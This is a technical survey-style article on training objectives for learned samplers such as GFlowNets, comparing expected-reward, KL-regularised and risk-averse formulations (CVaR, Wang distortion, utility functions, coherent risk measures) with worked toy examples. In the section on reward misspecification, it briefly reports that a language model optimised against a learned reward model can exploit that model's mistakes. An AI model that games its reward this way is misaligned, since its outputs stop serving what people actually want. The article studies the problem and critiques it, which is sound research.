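# Risk-Averse and Expected-Reward Objectives in Learned Samplers

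## How a learned sampler works, and where chance enters

A learned sampler is a machine-learning model that builds an object, such as a molecule, an image, a sentence or a plan of action, through a series of random choices. A reward function scores each finished object, and developers train the sampler to produce high-scoring objects more often. They usually do this by raising the expected reward, which is the average score over everything the sampler might produce. This average doesn't show how much the scores vary. A sampler that scores 5 every time has the same mean as one that scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, but someone who has to live with the worst result won't consider them equal. An objective that depends only on the mean is risk-neutral. A risk-averse objective depends on the whole distribution of rewards and gives extra weight to the low ones. A common choice is conditional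 value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes.

Rewards can vary for several unrelated reasons, and an objective that reduces one kind of variation may leave another unchanged or increase it.

### One small tree of choices

In a toy chemistry problem, a sampler starts with nothing, picks a ring or a chain as the skeleton, and then attaches fluorine or chlorine. Each partly built object is a state, each choice is an edge from one state to the next, and the sampler's policy is the rule that gives every edge its probability. Four finished molecules are possible. Their rewards R, invented for this example, are 6 for ring–fluorine, 2 for ring–chlorine, and 1 for each of the two chain molecules.

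*Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model as a step-by-step process that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Its states are partly cleaned images, and the last state is the finished object. A language model's states are unfinished texts, and each step adds one token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

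Reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a model by rewarding what it does, maximises expected reward. On the tree, the best policy chooses the ring and then fluorine every time, for a mean R of 6. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the same point about language models. The best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on the tied winners if there are several. Neither better search nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would change this. Real training runs stop short of that optimum, but the pressure towards it makes output less fluent and more repetitive, which researchers have observed in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

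Some tasks need only one best object, but *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) considers a laboratory that can run only a few rounds of tests, each on a large batch of molecules. The reward in such work is a quick estimate, from a docking simulation, of how well a molecule binds to a protein. Slower tests in cells or mice come later. If the simulation overrates a molecule, a batch of near-copies of it wastes a whole round. The paper therefore proposes drawing each object with probability proportional to its reward, and calls the resulting model a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. On the tree, ring–fluorine should then appear 60% of the time, ring–chlorine 20%, and each chain molecule 10%. This variety lowers mean R to 4.2, from the 6 obtained by always choosing ring–fluorine.

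### Getting the proportions right with flows

Hitting those percentages is harder than it looks, because the policy makes only local choices. At the first step it needs to reflect how much reward lies beyond the ring and how much beyond the chain, before either has become a molecule. A GFlowNet learns this quantity as a flow. The usual picture is of particles that enter at the start state and stream along the edges until they reach finished objects. Write F(s → s′) for the flow along an edge and F(s) for the total flow through a state. For every state s′ between the start and the finish, inflow must equal outflow:

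Σ F(s → s′) over all parents s  =  Σ F(s′ → s″) over all children s″

and for every finished object x, the flow that arrives must equal the reward, F(x) = R(x). These are the flow-matching conditions. The policy then gives each step its share of the flow:

P(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s)

On a tree, one can solve this by hand, working backwards from the leaves. Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues (2023) state in *Expected Flow Networks in Stochastic Environments and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that a state's flow on a tree is the sum of its children's flows. The ring state has a flow of 6 + 2 = 8, the chain state 1 + 1 = 2, and the start state 8 + 2 = 10. The policy picks the ring with probability 8/10 and then fluorine with probability 6/8, so it produces ring–fluorine with probability 6/10. It produces chain–chlorine with probability 2/10 × 1/2 = 1/10. Both match the target. Intermediate flows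 cancel along any path because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Bengio and colleagues prove by induction that the policy passes through any state s with probability F(s) divided by the start state's flow. It therefore produces each finished object x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the rewards.

Their proof also covers networks that are not trees. A chemist can assemble the same molecule in many orders, so several paths may end at one object. A method that treats such a network as a tree counts the object once per path and draws it with probability proportional to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of paths. Under this method, a second route to ring–fluorine, through a loose fluorine fragment, would raise its share from 60% to 12/16, or 75%, with no change in its reward. For real molecules the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps,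 and it favours large molecules because there are more ways to build them. Flow matching avoids this error because the two edges into ring–fluorine must carry 6 units in total, such as 3 and 3 or 4 and 2. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) shows that the designer can fix this split, called the backward policy, freely without changing the final proportions.

A neural network estimates the flows because nobody can solve the equations by hand for a space of billions of molecules. Training penalises the squared difference between the logarithms of the inflow and outflow at each state visited. The logarithms matter because flows near the start are vastly larger than flows near the leaves. The training paths can come from any exploratory policy that covers the space, not just the current policy, if the network is flexible enough to represent the right flows and the optimiser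 finds them. Both conditions matter a lot in practice.

### Staying close to a pretrained model

Image and language models start from a model that already produces sensible output, and developers want to improve the reward without wrecking it. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the pretrained distribution p₀:

maximise  E_q[r(x)] − τ · KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here q is the distribution the sampler draws from, and r is a score on any scale, including negative values. The KL divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p₀(x)) under q. It is zero when q and p₀ are the same and grows as q moves away from p₀. The temperature τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

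This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes three lines. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes it out for whole sequences of steps. Put both terms under one average, which gives τ times the mean under q of log(p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/τ) / q(x)). Let Z now stand for the sum of p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/τ) over all objects, and define

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/τ) / Z

The objective then equals τ log Z − τ · KL(q ‖ p*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p*, so p* is the unique best choice. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that requires only that the mean of exp(r/τ) under the pretrained model be finite, which always holds if the score has an upper limit. He also traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that the language-model literature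 largely rediscovered it.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/τ) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that this holds whether r comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of a mathematical answer.

In the earlier tree example, suppose a pretrained model favours chains. The table below compares the aims for r = log R and τ = 1, with percentages in the last column rounded.

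| Finished molecule | R | Maximise expected reward | Sample in proportion to R | Pretrained model | Pretrained model with reward, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring–fluorine | 6 | 100% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Ring–chlorine | 2 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Chain–fluorine | 1 | 0% | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Chain–chlorine | 1 | 0% | 10% | 40% | 24% |

Halving τ raises ring–fluorine from 35% to 71%, and as τ approaches zero, the last column approaches the pure-maximisation column. If the pretrained model is uniform over the four molecules, τ = 1 reproduces the GFlowNet's proportions exactly, so the GFlowNet and the KL-regularised sampler are closely related. The match is less straightforward on networks with several paths to one object, but *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) restates the known result that GFlowNet training is a form of reinforcement learning with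 an entropy bonus (a reward for staying random) once the designer has fixed the backward policy.

"Reward" has two meanings here. A GFlowNet's R is a positive sampling weight, whereas r must be exponentiated first. Using the tree's R values as r in the formula, with a uniform pretrained model and τ = 1, gives ring–fluorine 97% of the time instead of 60%. Mistakes in specifying the reward also occur in published work. Venkatraman and colleagues reported in 2024 that KL-regularised reinforcement learning missed parts of a simple two-dimensional test distribution, while their own GFlowNet loss recovered it. Deleu and colleagues traced the failure to a reward that did not sum to the required total along each path, which had changed the target. With the reward corrected, and with training data from outside the current policy, a basic reinforcement-learning method did as well as the GFlowNet loss.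 Deleu and colleagues also proved that the GFlowNet loss equals the loss of an older algorithm, Trust-PCL, up to a constant factor. The test was a toy problem, and they expect the more advanced loss to help on harder tasks.

Even when the exact solution is known, training may not reach it. For language models, the difficulty has been Z, which cannot be computed because it sums over every possible text. *FlowRL* (2025) brought GFlowNet-style training to mathematical and coding problems, using a small extra network to estimate Z for each prompt. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced that network's output with random noise, and average accuracy rose from 35.61% to 36.19%, so the estimate had contributed almost nothing. The estimate was also harmful, with the size of the update signal exceeding a million on 55 of 421 steps in the FlowRL training log they examined. Their replacement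 estimates log Z from the batch of answers that training already generates for each prompt. They claim only that the right distribution is a resting point of the method and do not guarantee that training reaches it.

### Four places where chance enters

So far each finished object has had one fixed, correct score, and the only dice have belonged to the sampler. Applications add more.

The same object can receive different scores. Two teachers might give the same essay 62 and 71, and repeated laboratory tests on one molecule can also give different results. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows*, point out that earlier GFlowNet methods assumed a reward that returns the same number every time. The KL-regularised objective allows noise in r but uses only each object's mean score, so it treats an object that always scores 6 the same as one that scores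 1 or 11 with equal probability.

Chance also enters through the sampler's own choices. A chatbot asked twice for a pancake recipe can give a good one and a bad one, even though neither the question nor anyone's taste has changed. On the tree, the proportional sampler produces one of the two worst molecules one time in five.

An action may not have its intended effect on the environment. Samplers that assemble objects inside a computer avoid this problem, because choosing to add a fluorine atom to a molecule always adds one. But the problem remains for a sampler that plays against an opponent, and Jiralerspong and colleagues show that in such settings the ordinary flow conditions sometimes have no solution.

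Finally, the reward function itself may be wrong. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on human judgements is always a proxy for what people want, and that a language model optimised against it can exploit its mistakes. The judgements are also inconsistent. In the projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time, and with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time. This disagreement starts as noise, because another annotator might have voted differently. Once training has turned the votes into a single fixed score, the noise becomes an error, and scoring the same text again gives the same number.

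That suggests a practical way to tell the four apart. If the same object gets a different score when it is scored again, the change is noise in the reward. When the same sampler is run repeatedly, differences between the objects' average scores come from the sampler's own choices. If repeating the same actions leads to a different end state, that suggests the environment is the source. Repetition can't reveal a wrong reward function, so detecting one requires another measurement, such as the slower test in mice.

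The remedies also conflict. If the scores 6, 2, 1 and 1 are fixed and correct, the way to remove the sampler's own randomness is to make ring–fluorine every time, as plain maximisation already recommends. If ring–fluorine instead scores 11 or 1 with equal chance, while ring–chlorine reliably scores 2, the mean still favours ring–fluorine, but a cautious enough designer would switch. And if ring–fluorine is toxic in a way that the reward function misses, the sampler that always makes it fails every time, while the proportional one fails 60% of the time. Bengio and colleagues list protection against a misspecified proxy among the uses of a GFlowNet's variety, though the same variety looks like a risk when the scores are correct. A laboratory that orders a "risk-averse sampler" therefore still has to specify whether it wants to guard against the sampler's randomness, variable scores or errors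 in the reward function.

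## How a formula expresses an attitude to risk

Suppose a laboratory test gives one molecule a reward R of 2.6 with probability 0.7 and 0.1 with probability 0.3, and gives another molecule 1.5 every time. The first has the higher mean, 0.7 × 2.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.85, so a risk-neutral developer prefers it. A cautious developer may prefer the second. To write that caution into a training objective, the developer needs a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of rewards into one number, which can then be compared with the certain 1.5.

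A risk measure takes only a distribution as input, so every formula below gives the same value whether the spread comes from the test, the sampler or the environment. The developer decides which source of randomness to be averse to by choosing the input distribution, and the formula then determines only how much a bad outcome matters.

Economists have two main ways of expressing an attitude to risk in a formula. They can change the value assigned to each outcome or the weight it is given.

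### Changing what outcomes are worth

The older method applies a utility function u to each reward and takes the mean of the result, E[u(R)]. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of how a rational person chooses. If u is concave, meaning that each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk-averse and prefers a sure reward to a gamble with the same mean. A convex u makes the person risk-seeking, and with a linear u only the mean reward matters. The certainty equivalent, which is the sure reward whose utility equals E[u(R)], converts the result back to units of reward.

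With u(R) = log R, the certainty equivalent is the geometric mean, 2.6^0.7 × 0.1^0.3, or about 0.98. This is far below the expected reward of 1.85 because a difference in logarithms depends on the ratio between the rewards, and 2.6 is 26 times 0.1. If the low reward approached zero, the geometric mean would too, however good the other outcome was.

Exponential utility, u(R) = −exp(−λR), has a dial for the strength of the aversion. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, gives its certainty equivalent under the name of entropic risk:

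−(1/λ) · ln E[exp(−λR)]

At λ = 1 the lottery is worth about 1.13, and at λ = 5 about 0.34. As λ approaches zero the value returns to the mean, and as λ grows it falls towards the worst outcome, 0.1. For small λ the formula is roughly the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. Changing the sign makes the formula risk-seeking. For example, replacing −λ with +1 throughout gives 2.28, which is above the mean. Farhi mistakenly swaps the labels "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" for a long-run version of this formula.

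A well-known weakness of utility functions is that they merge two reasons for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for sure than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but doesn't want to risk getting none. Expected utility has to give both of them the same concave curve, although the second drinker's enjoyment is linear.

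A utility curve that expresses a modest dislike of small risks can imply an absurd dislike of large ones, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000. Suppose someone who maximises expected utility would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110, whatever their wealth. Then they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum. Refusing the small bet at every level of wealth means that the value of an extra dollar falls by at least an eleventh for every $210 gained. That decline compounds, so even an infinite prize has only a limited utility, too little to offset the loss of $1,000.

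### Changing how much outcomes count

The alternative leaves the rewards alone and changes their weights according to rank, so that the worst outcomes get more weight than their probability. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman credit John Quiggin with first proposing this approach, in 1982, for gambles with known probabilities. Quiggin's rank-dependent utility transforms both values and weights, while Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 transforms only the weights.

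Ranks matter here because bending each probability separately can favour a plainly worse gamble, as it could in Tversky and Kahneman's earlier theory. If small probabilities count for more than their size, splitting one prize of 2.6 into many slightly smaller prizes, each with a small probability, can raise the total value. Bending the cumulative probabilities prevents this, because the weights always add up to one and the near-identical prizes share the weight that the single prize would have had.

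The quantile function Q makes the procedure concrete. Q(u) is the reward below which a fraction u of outcomes falls, so for the lottery Q(u) is 0.1 for u up to 0.3 and 2.6 above that. Drawing u evenly between 0 and 1 and averaging Q(u) gives the ordinary mean. A distortion risk measure first passes u through an increasing function g, which also runs from 0 to 1, and averages what it finds there. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use for GFlowNets:

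ρ(R) = ∫₀¹ Q(g(u)) du

If g(u) lies below u, the formula uses a worse outcome than an even draw would, so the value can't exceed the mean. If g(u) lies above u, the measure is risk-seeking. For the measure to be averse to every widening of the spread, g must also be convex, though it can be a straight line. If g crosses the diagonal, the attitude is mixed. In a two-outcome lottery whose bad outcome has probability 0.3, g affects the value only through the weight on that outcome, which is the share of draws for which g(u) is at or below 0.3.

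Conditional value-at-risk at level α uses g(u) = αu, a straight line that never reaches the best outcomes:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q(u) du

At α = 0.5, the worst half of the lottery consists of all the bad outcomes, which have probability 0.3, and good outcomes with probability 0.2. Its mean is (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.6)/0.5 = 1.10. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth contains only bad outcomes, so the value is 0.1.

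Many accounts describe CVaR as the mean of all rewards at or below the α-quantile, but Farhi notes that this shortcut works only if the quantile function rises everywhere. In the lottery, the median is 2.6 and no outcome exceeds it, so the shortcut returns the full mean of 1.85. The same problem arises with automatic pass-or-fail scores, where many outcomes share the same reward.

Farhi also gives a second formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, which avoids sorting the outcomes:

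CVaR_α(R) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[max(b − R, 0)] }

Here b is a target, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For α = 0.5, setting b = 2.6 gives 2.6 − (0.3 × 2.5)/0.5 = 1.10. Lowering b reduces the first term by more than it reduces the shortfall penalty, while raising b makes even the good outcome fall short. With b fixed, the objective is an ordinary expectation, so standard training methods can improve it step by step.

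CVaR ignores everything above its cut-off. Wang's distortion keeps every outcome in play:

g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The formula converts a rank into a position on that curve, moves it by η standard deviations, and converts it back. A negative η moves every rank towards the bad end. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the result is their mean plus η standard deviations. With η = −0.75, the bad outcome's weight rises from 0.30 to about 0.59, and the lottery is worth about 1.13. With η = +0.75, it is worth about 2.35.

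The last of the common choices is the probability-weighting curve from Tversky and Kahneman's theory:

g(u) = u^η / (u^η + (1 − u)^η)^(1/η)

The curve is concave near 0 and convex near 1. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) set η to 0.71 in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* because an earlier psychological study had found that this value matched human subjects best. Zhang and colleagues use the same setting. In the formula above, it gives the bad outcome a weight of only 0.26, so the lottery is worth about 1.95, which is more than its mean. This is odd for a curve meant to imitate people, who are usually cautious about such gambles.

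The explanation is that the two fields apply the curve differently. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman start from the best outcome and work down. The curve then turns the 0.7 chance of 2.6 into a weight of about 0.60 and leaves 0.40 for the bad outcome, so the lottery is worth about 1.60 if utility is linear in money. The gap widens for rare disasters. A worst outcome with a 5% chance gets a weight of about 14% in Tversky and Kahneman's version but less than 2% when the curve goes inside Q. A sampler that uses the curve inside Q therefore nearly ignores the unlikely extremes that people overweight in Tversky and Kahneman's theory. Dabney and colleagues themselves observe that this setting reduces the impact of the tails. The claim that such a sampler behaves more like a person doesn't hold for the outcomes that risk aversion is mostly about.

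The words "concave" and "convex" cause a related confusion. Some papers average Q(u) with weights from a distortion G, written ∫ Q(u) dG(u). Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote that this equals the form above when G is the inverse of g. Taking the inverse flips the curve, so risk aversion corresponds to a convex g but a concave G. Dabney and colleagues write both forms as though they used the same function, and their rule that concave means averse is correct only for G. Zhang and colleagues call Wang's curve convex for positive η, but it is concave in their own formula. These errors don't matter for CVaR and Wang, because the developer sets the level or the sign directly.

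| Rule | Weight on the 0.1 outcome | Value of the lottery | Better than a sure 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 1.85 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (log utility) | 0.30, values bent | 0.98 | No |
| Exponential utility, λ = 1 | 0.30, values bent | 1.13 | No |
| Median | 0 | 2.60 | Yes |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.10 | No |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | No |
| Wang, η = −0.75 | 0.59 | 1.13 | No |
| Probability weighting, 0.71, inside Q | 0.26 | 1.95 | Yes |
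| Probability weighting, 0.71, from the best outcome down | 0.40 | 1.60 | Yes |

Yoo, Park and Woo (2024), in *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, treat CVaR, the median, Wang's distortion and probability weighting as weighted averages of quantiles. They doubt that any one of these suits every use. For example, a delivery company might want its self-driving car to put punctuality first, while a family with small children would not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes distortion measures as turning a learned distribution of returns into an objective. Changing the attitude to risk then only requires drawing the quantile level u differently.

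Despite that convenience, the effects are hard to predict. Dabney and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games with several distortions and compared their mean scores. On Asterix and Assault, both risk-averse settings beat the risk-neutral agent, even though only the risk-neutral agent was trained to maximize the mean. CVaR at 0.1 did worse than the risk-neutral agent on two other games. The researchers had expected the risk-seeking agent to explore more, but it did clearly worse on three of the six games. They don't know why risk aversion helped, but suggest that it may encourage an agent to stay alive longer, which also earns points in many games.

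### Judging by a single quantile

The median looks like the most optimistic rule in the table. It is the quantile Q(0.5), which is 2.6 for this lottery because more than half the outcomes are that good. In finance, a low quantile used this way is called value-at-risk. If the bad reward drops from 0.1 to −1,000, the mean falls to about −298 and CVaR at 0.5 to about −599, but the median stays at 2.6. A quantile depends on how many outcomes lie below it, not on how bad they are. CVaR averages over those outcomes, so it falls whenever any of them gets worse.

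Some economists nevertheless defend choosing by a quantile. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied agents who maximise a quantile of their utility, and Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, worked out which patterns of choice identify them. Such an agent has a fixed level between 0 and 1 and picks the option whose quantile at that level is highest. Level 0 gives the maxmin rule, which considers only the worst case, and level 1 gives maxmax, which considers only the best. Critics have long objected that a maxmin chooser would never drive or invest. The levels in between are less extreme, but a small change in level can reverse the choice. An agent takes the sure 1.5 over the lottery at any level up to and including 0.3, and switches to the lottery above that.

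A quantile objective is attractive because it uses only the order of the outcomes. School grades and online ratings are ordered, but there is no given measure of how much better an A is than a B. To calculate expected utility, we have to make up those distances, which may then determine the choice. A quantile is also not easily distorted by a few enormous values, and it exists even for distributions so heavy-tailed that they have no mean.

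This matters for samplers because their rewards often have an arbitrary scale. Switching from R to log R leaves every comparison of medians unchanged but changes CVaR a great deal. At level 0.5, the CVaR of R is 1.10, while the CVaR of log R, converted back to the units of R, is 0.37. Taking logarithms first combines two kinds of caution, because the logarithm gives less value to further increases in reward and CVaR puts all the weight on the worst outcomes. A developer who uses log-rewards for numerical convenience may combine them unintentionally.

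There is some evidence that people choose this way. *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, a 2025 article in *Theoretical Economics*, cites an experiment on choosing investments. When participants could clearly see how the payoffs differed, their portfolios were closer to a quantile maximiser's than to those of someone trading off mean against variance. However, Rostek says that nobody should use the rule where the spread of outcomes is a concern. That excludes most of the decisions in which a developer would want a risk-averse sampler.

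Manski's second model maximises the chance of exceeding a fixed threshold, and Farhi's method does the same for total reward. Farhi's main example is a driver who wants the best chance of arriving within a time budget. This goal makes sense when being an hour late is no worse than being a minute late. Otherwise, it has the same flaw as the median, which is that it ignores how bad the bad outcomes are.

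### Which measures are coherent

Banks face a similar problem when they decide how much capital to hold against possible losses. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure should have, and called any measure with all four coherent. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit that paper with starting the whole axiomatic theory. For rewards, where higher is better and ρ is the value, the properties are:

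- **Monotonicity:** if R is at least as high as S in every case, then ρ(R) ≥ ρ(S).
- **Translation invariance:** adding a sure amount c adds exactly c, so ρ(R + c) = ρ(R) + c.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every reward by k ≥ 0 multiplies the value by k.
- **Superadditivity:** ρ(R + S) ≥ ρ(R) + ρ(S), so holding two risks together is never worse than valuing them apart.

The median fails the last test. Adding the rewards from two independent copies of the lottery gives a total of 5.2 with probability 0.49, 2.7 with probability 0.42 and 0.2 with probability 0.09. The median of this total is 2.7, but the two separate medians add up to 5.2, so measured by the median, spreading the risk over two copies appears to lose almost half the value. CVaR at 0.5 rises instead, from 2 × 1.10 = 2.20 to 2.25, because the two bad outcomes seldom coincide. Farhi's text lists value-at-risk among the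 coherent measures, but this example shows that it isn't one.

Both utility formulas also fail. The geometric mean is not translation invariant, because adding 1 to each reward raises it by more than 1, from 0.98 to 2.52. Exponential utility is translation invariant but not positively homogeneous. Doubling both rewards at λ = 1 raises its value from 1.13 to 1.39, but homogeneity requires 2.26. The same example violates superadditivity, since doubling a lottery is the same as adding it to itself. Exponential utility does belong to the wider class of convex risk measures, which must satisfy a weaker property in place of homogeneity and superadditivity. A developer who rescales rewards from 0–1 to 0–100 with exponential utility has to divide λ by 100 to keep the same attitude to risk, whereas CVaR needs no adjustment.

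Acerbi (2002) showed in *Spectral measures of risk* that a weighted average of quantiles is a coherent measure exactly when the weights are non-negative, add up to one, and never increase from worse outcomes to better ones. The mean, CVaR and Wang's distortion with a negative η all qualify, but neither version of probability weighting does. Every coherent measure is also a worst-case average over a set of altered probabilities, which is useful when the reward itself is uncertain.

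Superadditivity is a natural requirement for a bank's risk measure, because a bank holds all its positions at once. It is less clearly appropriate for a sampler that delivers one molecule at a time and never adds two rewards together. A developer could reasonably drop the requirement for such a sampler, but would still want a measure that depends on how bad the worst outcomes are.

### The quarrel over independence

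Changing weights by rank has a price, because it breaks the independence axiom, one of the foundations of expected utility. Suppose you prefer A to B. The axiom says that you should still prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", since C is the same either way. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais constructed two choices in which most people violate it:

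| | Option | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | L1 | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| | L2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |
| Second choice | L3 | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| | L4 | $1 million for certain |

Most people choose L1 over L2 and L4 over L3, but no utility function allows both choices. L1 and L2 share an 89% chance of nothing, which cancels, so preferring L1 means that 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) is greater than 0.11·u($1m). L3 and L4 share an 89% chance of $1 million, which also cancels, so preferring L4 means that the same sum is less than 0.11·u($1m).

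Professionals also make choices that violate independence. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers bets on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index. In one problem, 68% chose a certain $25,000 over a bet that could pay $75,000, $25,000 or nothing, depending on the index. Both options paid $25,000 in one range of the index. When the researchers changed that shared payment to zero, 77% preferred the bet with the chance of $75,000. The combination of choices that independence forbids appeared in 53% of the managers and in 46% of 98 Stanford students who bet on a football game.

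A survey of what people do can't show that they are right to do it. The philosopher Lara Buchak takes up that question, asking whether people who break expected utility are still taking rational means to their ends. She thinks they can be. In her view a person needs a utility function and probabilities, and also has to decide how much weight the worse possibilities should get against the better ones. Nothing in the first two settles the third. Her risk-weighted expected utility generalises Quiggin's theory. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, start from the utility of the worst, and add each improvement with a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well:

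u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed over i = 2, 3, …

A convex r makes a person cautious because improvements that occur only in a few lucky cases count for less than their probability. With r(p) = p³ and every dollar valued equally, L1 is worth $5,000 against $1,331 for L2, and L4 is worth $1 million against about $974,000 for L3. Both of the usual choices therefore follow even though u is linear. The theory can also represent the two coffee drinkers differently, one with a concave u and the other with a convex r. CVaR at 0.5 fits the theory too, with an r that is zero up to 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1.

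Defenders of expected utility reply that the outcomes are badly described. Getting nothing in L3 also means knowing that you gave up a certain million, and the contradiction disappears once the description includes that regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that if any difference in circumstances can make a new outcome, the axioms may no longer rule anything out. Critics of rank-based theories also argue that a person who follows one will sometimes turn down free information, and will make plans and then abandon them halfway, which matters once a sampler acts in several steps.

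Yaari replaced the independence axiom with a different one. Dabney and colleagues explain the change in terms of two kinds of mixing. Under independence, someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A when a coin toss might replace either option with C. Yaari's axiom instead requires the preference to hold when each option's payoffs are blended with those of C, provided the payoffs are comonotone, meaning that a single random number drives them all up and down together. Dabney and colleagues call the two approaches "fundamentally equivalent", which is too strong, since rank-based weights easily reproduce the Allais choices and no utility function does.

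The regret defence is hard to apply to a sampler. A reward function that scores one finished object at a time doesn't take into account what else the sampler might have made, so it can't subtract anything for missing a certain outcome. A developer who wants the caution of someone choosing L4 would have to make the reward depend on the alternatives, or accept a rank-based objective, which violates independence.

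## What risk aversion changes when the aim is to sample, not to maximise

Suppose a laboratory can make either the lottery molecule, whose reward R is 2.6 with probability 0.7 and 0.1 with probability 0.3, or a safe molecule whose reward is always 2.6. The lottery molecule never beats the safe one and sometimes does much worse, so a developer who maximises expected reward and one who maximises CVaR would both make the safe molecule every time.

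Attitudes to risk matter when neither option is better in every case. The sure reward of 1.5, for example, has a lower mean than the lottery but a higher CVaR. *Value Flows* (2025) includes a small decision problem in which the best choice also depends on the objective. An agent moves along a chain of states and chooses between two actions, "replace" and "not replace". The policy with the highest expected return never replaces and accepts a widely varying reward near the end of the chain, where the policy with the highest CVaR at 0.1 replaces.

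A sampler draws each molecule with probability proportional to its weight, which here is the value that a risk measure assigns to the molecule's reward. Changing the risk measure therefore changes the probability of drawing every molecule whose reward is uncertain, even when a maximiser would still choose the same molecule.

| Rule | Lottery's weight | Lottery's share against a sure 1.5 | Lottery's share against a sure 2.6 | Chance that a draw yields 0.1, against a sure 2.6 |
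|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample by the mean | 1.85 | 55% | 42% | 12% |
| Sample by CVaR at 0.5 | 1.10 | 42% | 30% | 9% |
| Sample by the geometric mean | 0.98 | 39% | 27% | 8% |
| Sample by CVaR at 0.1 | 0.10 | 6% | 3.7% | 1% |
| Maximise the mean | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximise CVaR at 0.1 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These weights penalise noise in the score of a single molecule. They don't remove the sampler's own randomness, so even the most risk-averse sampler in the table still occasionally generates the lottery molecule.

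### The caution already in the usual loss

The geometric-mean row describes how a standard GFlowNet samples when trained on noisy rewards, even if no one chooses a risk measure. Zhang and colleagues proved (Proposition 1) that it draws each object x with probability proportional to exp(E[log R(x)]), the geometric mean of the object's rewards.

The proof depends on the squared logarithm in the training loss. Let F be the flow that the network sends to x. Each time training visits x, it receives a fresh noisy R and pays a penalty of (log F − log R)². Write m for E[log R]. The average penalty is then

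E[(log F − log R)²] = (log F − m)² + Var(log R)

because the cross term averages to zero. The network can't affect the variance of log R, so it can only reduce the first term, which reaches zero at F = exp(m). Apart from that constant, the loss is the one that a fixed reward of exp(m) would produce, and everything already proved about fixed rewards applies. For the lottery, exp(m) is the 0.98 in the table.

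The argument also applies to trajectory balance, a popular loss that compares the logarithms for a whole path, because log R is still the only random term. Bengio and colleagues had already noted this effect of a noisy reward under trajectory balance in *GFlowNet Foundations*.

The result assumes a flexible network, enough training, and a new measurement at each visit. If a laboratory tests the lottery molecule once and stores the answer, the network receives a fixed reward of either 2.6 or 0.1, so the molecule's share is either 50% or 3.7%. More replication at each visit makes this sampler less cautious, even with the same objective. If the laboratory runs two tests at each visit and averages them before taking the logarithm, the molecule's weight rises from 0.98 to 1.47 and its share from 27% to 36%.

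A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so the standard GFlowNet is risk-averse in R whenever R is noisy. The effect is small for modest noise: if the standard deviation is 10% of the mean, the weight is only about 0.5% below the mean. But the effect can be very large when some rewards are close to zero. Lowering the lottery's bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.0001 hardly changes its mean, so a mean-weighted sampler would still draw it 41% of the time, while the standard GFlowNet would draw it 4.5% of the time instead of 27%. Developers often impose a minimum reward just to keep the logarithm finite, but when rewards are noisy, that minimum also affects how risk-averse the sampler is.

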